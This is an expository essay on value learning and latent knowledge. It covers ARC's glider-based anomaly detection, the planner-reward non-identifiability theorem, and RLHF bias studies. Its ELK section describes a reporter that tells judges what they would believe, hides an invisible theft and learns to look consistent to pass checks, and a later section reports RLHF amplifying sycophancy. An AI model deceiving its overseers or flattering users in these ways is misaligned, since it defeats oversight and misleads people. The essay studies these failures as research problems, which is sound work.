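The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, looks for a concept by asking why a model predicts that certain observations occur together. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

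Some scientists can see only two cells, A and B, which are 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each is alive on 0.1 percent of steps. If the cells were independent, A would be alive and B would be alive exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001 percent of steps, but this happens on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it looks like. They train a model to reproduce the readings. Internally, the model fills a grid at random with 10 percent live cells, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the states of A and B.

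To find the glider in this model, ARC looks for an argument that explains the correlation. The simplest argument assumes that all cells are independent at every step, so it predicts no correlation. A better argument adds that the five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid with a probability of about 0.004 percent per location. If the path is clear, the glider then moves under the rules through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This argument predicts the pattern on about 0.004 percent of steps, 40 times the rate predicted if cells were independent and slightly less than half the true rate.

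The argument can also be used to detect gliders. In a new case where B follows A, a glider caused the readings if the five cells appeared and the path was clear. Otherwise, something else did. Nobody has to recognize the glider by eye, which matters for models too large to read.

This is harder when the correlation has more than one cause. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 percent of the correlation and another pattern, called an acorn, accounts for the rest. ARC's approach accepts any argument that explains at least 99.9 percent of the correlation in the training data, and flags a new case if any accepted argument fails to cover it. An argument based only on gliders meets this threshold but doesn't cover acorns, so the detector flags a new case caused by an acorn.

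The same rule can flag every new case, because each has some property that almost no training case has, such as a certain combination of live cells far away. An argument that applies only when this property is absent still explains nearly all the training data but doesn't cover the new case. Looking for the simplest argument might exclude such irrelevant conditions, but ARC is not pursuing this. It hopes to exclude them through the structure of the arguments, for example by finding one argument that explains the training data and then considering only parts of that argument.

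Another problem is that the original argument includes how gliders form in the starting grid, so it doesn't cover a glider produced by a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders repeatedly. ARC suggested looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider in flight rather than its origin, but was not sure this would work.

The approach also changes what a concept refers to. By ARC's reasoning, an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because its colour, taste and seeds go together for a different reason than usual. ARC first saw this result as a flaw but later decided it was correct. The same reasoning may give the wrong answer for diamonds. The programmers would want to count a stone made by a new process as a diamond, because its carbon atoms have the right arrangement, but an argument that begins with diamonds forming underground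 would not cover it. Here too, the method would have to pick out the latest common cause, which is the arrangement of the atoms.

By 2026 the programme had moved away from detectors of this kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes work on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of from sample outputs. The central conjecture is that, for any type of network, some such method does at least as well as sampling when averaged over random weights. For one simple type of network, ARC has a method that does this with less computation than sampling.

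Trained networks are not random, so the estimates need information about the structure that training has added. The researcher's best guess is that this information should be compressed descriptions based on sophistication with limits on running time. One description may not be enough. For example, a short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed specifies all of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, but running that program means repeating the training. A series of longer and faster programs might describe the structure more usefully. ARC also plans to record structure as it forms during training, because extracting it from a finished network may be impossible.

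The researcher calls many of these ideas half-baked and reports that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. Work on mechanistic anomaly detection, the general version of checking whether a glider caused the readings, is mostly on hold. Nobody has yet turned the problem into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

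## Can it separate what people value from the mistakes they make?

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, judgments or feedback. It seems to require separating a person's values from their mistakes, much as the record of the planets required separating the law from the noise. Suppose a shopper prefers apples to cake but picks up cake by accident one time in ten. The shortest two-part code for a long record of these choices puts the preference and the error rate in the model and encodes the individual slips as noise.

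Many value-learning methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose an action with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 1, someone who chooses an apple nine times as often as cake values the apple about 2.2 units (ln 9) more than the cake.

But human mistakes often follow patterns, and a good predictor learns them, as with the dog labels. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Using the digits improves predictions of the offers, so their effect counts as structure along with the person's tastes. The noisily rational account would treat this effect as a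 real difference in how much people value the goods. Conversely, a sincere wish that someone acts on only once looks like noise.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person using two functions. The reward R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and ignorance. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy.

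Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. So even knowing everything someone does would not rule out any account of what they want.

Suppose a person takes an apple in the morning and cake in the evening, when they are tired. The table gives five pairs that fit this policy, with the snacks a helper should serve to maximize the reward.

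| Planner | Reward | Best snack, morning and evening |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, takes the snack with the highest reward | 1 for the snack the person takes, 0 for the other | apple, cake |
| Anti-rational, takes the snack with the lowest reward | −1 for the snack the person takes, 0 for the other | cake, apple |
| Takes an apple, then cake, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | no difference |
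| Rational in the morning, takes cake when tired | 1 for apples, 0 for cake | apple, apple |
| Anti-rational in the morning, takes cake when tired | −1 for apples, 0 for cake | cake, cake |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour, but every possible menu is best under at least one of their rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong call pairs like the first three degenerate. If the person regrets the cake each night, most people would choose the fourth pair, which we can call the intended pair. The fifth is the intended pair with both the planner and the reward reversed.

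A helper that doesn't know the reward cannot rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and others about regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour may not determine a reward. The first is that doubling every reward doesn't change a person's choices, but it doesn't change their preferences either. The second is that several rewards may explain a rational person's choices in one setting, but watching the person in enough other settings can rule out the wrong ones. More settings don't necessarily help when the planner is unknown, because the pairs in the table can be extended to any number of situations.

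### Does simplicity favour the right pair?

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that preferring the pair with the shortest program does not exclude the degenerate pairs. A short program can take the simplest pair that fits the policy, run its planner on its reward to get the policy, and then build any of the three degenerate pairs from that policy. If these steps take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes at most c bits, so the intended pair and its reverse have nearly the same length.

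If c is 50, each degenerate pair has at least 2^(−50) of the simplest pair's weight in Solomonoff induction. Data can't change this ratio, because any given action has the same probability under every pair. Changing the programming language can also make a difference of more than 50 bits.

The theorem depends on the language. Mindermann and Armstrong note that one could design a language in which the intended pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore restrict the result to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number from a list, have short programs.

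The reversed pair is especially hard to rule out. A program that stores penalties and picks the lowest is about as short as one that stores rewards and picks the highest, and engineers write both kinds. An observer can't tell from the behaviour or the program's length whether the stored numbers measure something the person wants or wants to avoid.

### Does the intended pair need extra bits?

This proof does not rule out the intended pair being the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is probably longer than the degenerate pairs, but their arguments are mostly qualitative.

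Their main argument is that the intended pair also specifies how far each choice falls short of the best one. In the snack example, the shortfall is 0 in the morning and 1 in the evening. For a real person, the pair would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation, including how much more irrelevant numbers seem to affect offers for chocolate than offers for wine. In each degenerate pair, the shortfall is the same everywhere.

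Let b be the complete table of these shortfalls. A short program can compute both π and b from the intended pair, so up to a constant,

K(intended pair) ≥ K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs have a complexity of about K(π). The intended pair is therefore much longer than they are if the shortest program for a person's behaviour reveals little about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

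Mindermann and Armstrong give several reasons to expect this. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. If judgments about rationality vary this much while the behaviour stays the same, a particular set of judgments must contain information that the behaviour does not. They add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for deriving values from behaviour and not found one.

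### Laws and starting conditions

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Suppose a person's brain works by combining certain wants with certain biases. The shortest program for the policy might then contain the intended planner and reward. A degenerate pair has to contain the policy, so it would also contain the intended pair, plus a few extra bits. In the formula above, K(b | π*) would be close to zero.

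Armstrong answered that if Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, there would be a simple way to get from behaviour to biases, and that our failure to find one is evidence against the hypothesis. But under the hypothesis, that way is to find the shortest program for the behaviour and read the biases from it. Nobody can carry out that search for a real person, and no algorithm can do it in general, so our failure is weak evidence.

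Kokotajlo's main argument compares the problem to physics. Physicists describe the history of the universe, E, as the result of applying laws to starting conditions. In degenerate versions of this description, the starting conditions are empty and the law is that E happens, or the starting conditions are E itself and the law does nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest description of E. The true laws and conditions are complicated and not yet fully known, and they contain information that E lacks, because they also determine what would have happened under other conditions. Kokotajlo concluded that the argument proves too much, because if these points show that simplicity cannot identify values, they should also show that it cannot identify the laws of physics.

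One commenter replied that physicists can predict events without the split, whereas a value learner needs it because the helper will maximize only the reward. Kokotajlo gave two reasons why science needs the split too. First, scientists ask what would have happened if something had been different, and under the law "E happens", posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. Second, scientists know only part of the history, so a degenerate law that fits everything so far might fail tomorrow.

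Incomplete data make the problem easier in physics, because new observations can disprove a degenerate law, just as they can disprove a program that stores past coin tosses. Another commenter suggested answering hypothetical questions by adding the imagined event to the data and using a predictor to forecast what comes next. Scientists can also create similar conditions in an experiment, although Kokotajlo objected that an experiment only adds one more event that did happen.

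None of this helps with the snack example, because the five pairs agree about what the person does and would do in any situation the policy covers, so no experiment on the person's choices can separate them. Kokotajlo argued that any theory in physics also has a reversed version in which two changes cancel out, such as one that swaps the names of positive and negative charge throughout. No prediction or decision in physics depends on which charge we call positive, but reversing the reward changes what a helper does, because it then serves cake to someone who wants apples.

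The comparison with physics is a good reply to the claim that the intended pair must be longer, but it does not solve the problem of the reversed pair. Kokotajlo also suspected that simplicity is not enough. Better theories of the brain will probably have many parts, and people will have to argue about which parts a machine should serve. The commenter who defended prediction without the split doubted that people have anything like a single reward in their heads.

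Simplicity still seems to help in some cases. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who donates little, publicly, and to ineffective charities. This person may care about the poor but have a long list of special weaknesses, or may want to look generous. Both explanations fit, but the second is much shorter, and many of us would believe it for that reason. But in judging this way, we already assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that we attribute preferences to find out what to satisfy, which is a different aim from predicting behaviour.

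### Telling the truth or predicting the judge

A similar choice arises with questions of fact. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. If a thief is going to replace the diamond with a fake, the predictor may have to represent the theft internally, even though the camera will show nothing wrong. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

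People train the reporter on cases they can judge with confidence. Two kinds of reporter do well on these cases. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers in easy cases, but if the theft is invisible on camera, the translator says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it is still there. If the judges make any mistakes in training, the simulator fits their answers better because it reproduces the mistakes. Penalizing program length more heavily, as Kaarel proposed for the dog labels, can correct this only if the translator is the shorter program.

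The translator may well be longer than the simulator. A simulator needs a model of human reasoning, whose size does not depend on the predictor. A translator must connect human concepts to the predictor's, which can take more bits the more the two differ. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits and the translator takes 100,000 for each level of physics between "diamond" and the predictor's basic quantities. With three levels the translator is shorter, but with twenty it is twice as long.

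Christiano and colleagues consider other ways to favour the translator and look for a case where each fails. A limit on computing time might help, since the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to reason through the evidence again. But if the human reasoning is easy and the predictor is enormous, the simulator can still be faster. People could also compare answers across cases. If two thefts are nearly identical and the reporter mentions only the one visible on camera, it is probably simulating a judge. A reporter could pass this check by learning to make its answers look consistent, though Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this is far from watertight. A later proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses this state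 as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

This problem is easier in one respect than finding a person's values. The two reporters disagree about the hidden theft, so opening the vault shows which one is right. The predictor's internal state also contains evidence about the diamond. In the snack example, the intended pair and its reverse always predict the same behavior, so watching the person can't show which pair is right.

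### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People do judge each other's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share normative assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A value learner would need similar ones.

In the snack example, two assumptions are enough. If we assume that the person chooses well when rested, the apple must be the better snack in the morning, which leaves only the first and fourth pairs in the table. If we also assume that the same snack is best at both times, only the fourth remains. But some people prefer cake in the evening. For them the second assumption is false, and a helper that relied on it would treat a real preference as a mistake.

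Armstrong thought that two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would still fit. Ruling those out takes more information, until one has practically written down the intended pair by hand. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a small set of assumptions will let a learner infer the rest from data. One attempt they call promising uses a flexible planner that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a person's systematic errors.

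What people say about themselves looks like a better source of evidence about their values, but using it requires another normative assumption. One commenter pointed out that a person who says "If I were more rational, I would be exercising" gives information about the planner as well as the behaviour. Armstrong replied that speaking is also an action. The words are evidence about values only if we assume that the speaker is usually sincere and well informed, which is a fairly mild assumption.

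Another source is the role a concept plays. Kaarel observed that "Is this a chair?" is a different question from "Would my teacher call this a chair?" A pupil can check a teacher's labels by asking whether people can sit on the object, or use it when they work or dine. Mathematicians used integrals successfully for about two centuries before anyone defined them rigorously, and Kaarel suggests that the properties they expected of integrals were enough to determine what an integral is. These checks let a pupil correct a teacher without better labels. They are harder to apply to values, because people who disagree about what is good often disagree about what the concept is for.

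Some properties of a concept can expose errors. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a judge who accepts both has made a mistake. If someone approves of a plan when they hear about it first and rejects it when they hear about it second, at least one answer does not reflect a stable view of the plan. These tests don't detect a bias that affects every answer in the same way, or a reporter that has learned to look consistent.

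### Learning from biased feedback

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward function to people's comparisons between answers and then trains the model to get a high reward. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if raters prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken opinion, the learned reward favours agreement and training strengthens the model's tendency to agree. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model with unlimited capacity, so more data from the same raters would not fix the problem.

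*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the noisily rational model but lets β, the assumed rationality, vary. It uses a language model to detect comparisons in which psychologists would expect people to choose badly, and changes β for those. This improved the learned reward even when the detection was imperfect. The method depends on the normative assumption that choices psychologists classify as biased are not what people really want. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model override people's explicit choices risks paternalism.

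Chan and colleagues, cited in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), show that irrationality can even help an observer infer a reward, if the observer models it correctly. In the example at the start of this section, a perfectly rational shopper would always take the apple, and the observer would learn only that apples are better. If the shopper slips one time in ten, an observer who knows β can also work out how much better they are.

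Some mistakes disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer a reward from someone who is still learning which actions are best. A permanent bias is harder to deal with. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at random. The user learns from each result but sometimes misperceives it, and an observer sees only the choices.

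Suppose the user recognizes 90 percent of successes but mistakes 30 percent of failures for successes. Two options with true success rates of 80 and 40 percent then seem to succeed 78 and 54 percent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really had those rates would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so no test can tell the two users apart better than guessing, however long the observer watches. Here the bias doesn't change which option seems better. If the user mistook failures for successes more often than they recognized real successes, the worse option would seem better, and the choices still would not reveal the bias.

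Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. They model the bias as a tendency to overlook failures that grows stronger as the user becomes more confident in an option. Suppose a user's belief about an option is equivalent to having seen 9 successes and 1 failure, which gives an estimated success rate of 90 percent. The observer then makes the option fail 90 times in a row. An unbiased user's estimate falls to 9 percent, and the user almost certainly switches if another option looks reasonably good. A user who perceives every failure as a success raises the estimate to 99 percent and stays.

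The test works only if the user is already confident and the observer knows how the user learns and chooses. These are assumptions about the planner, so the result does not contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. The main version of the test also forces the user to keep choosing the failing option, though Biechy and colleagues describe a milder version that does not. They leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. The test can also fail for a fixed bias like the one in the previous example.

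A learner may also leave out some of its teacher's errors without any special correction. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a GPT-4-level model, trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model, outperformed its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. Proposed explanations include the student's greater capacity, stronger penalties against overfitting, and stopping training before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about.

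*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out which errors a student inherits from its teacher when it can represent only certain functions. Its proofs cover linear learners and squared error. In the simplest case, the student copies all of the error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, teachers with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the largest error. So a model powerful enough to learn human values may also be powerful enough to learn most human biases.

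Unlabelled data cannot show how much to trust each teacher. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers give identical labels but the truth differs, so the best mixture weights the first teacher 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other. A few labels known to be free of systematic error can settle the question. The number of labels needed for m teachers depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student uses. Someone can get such a label in the vault example by opening the door and looking for the diamond, but to get one for values, they first have to decide which of a person's judgments to trust.
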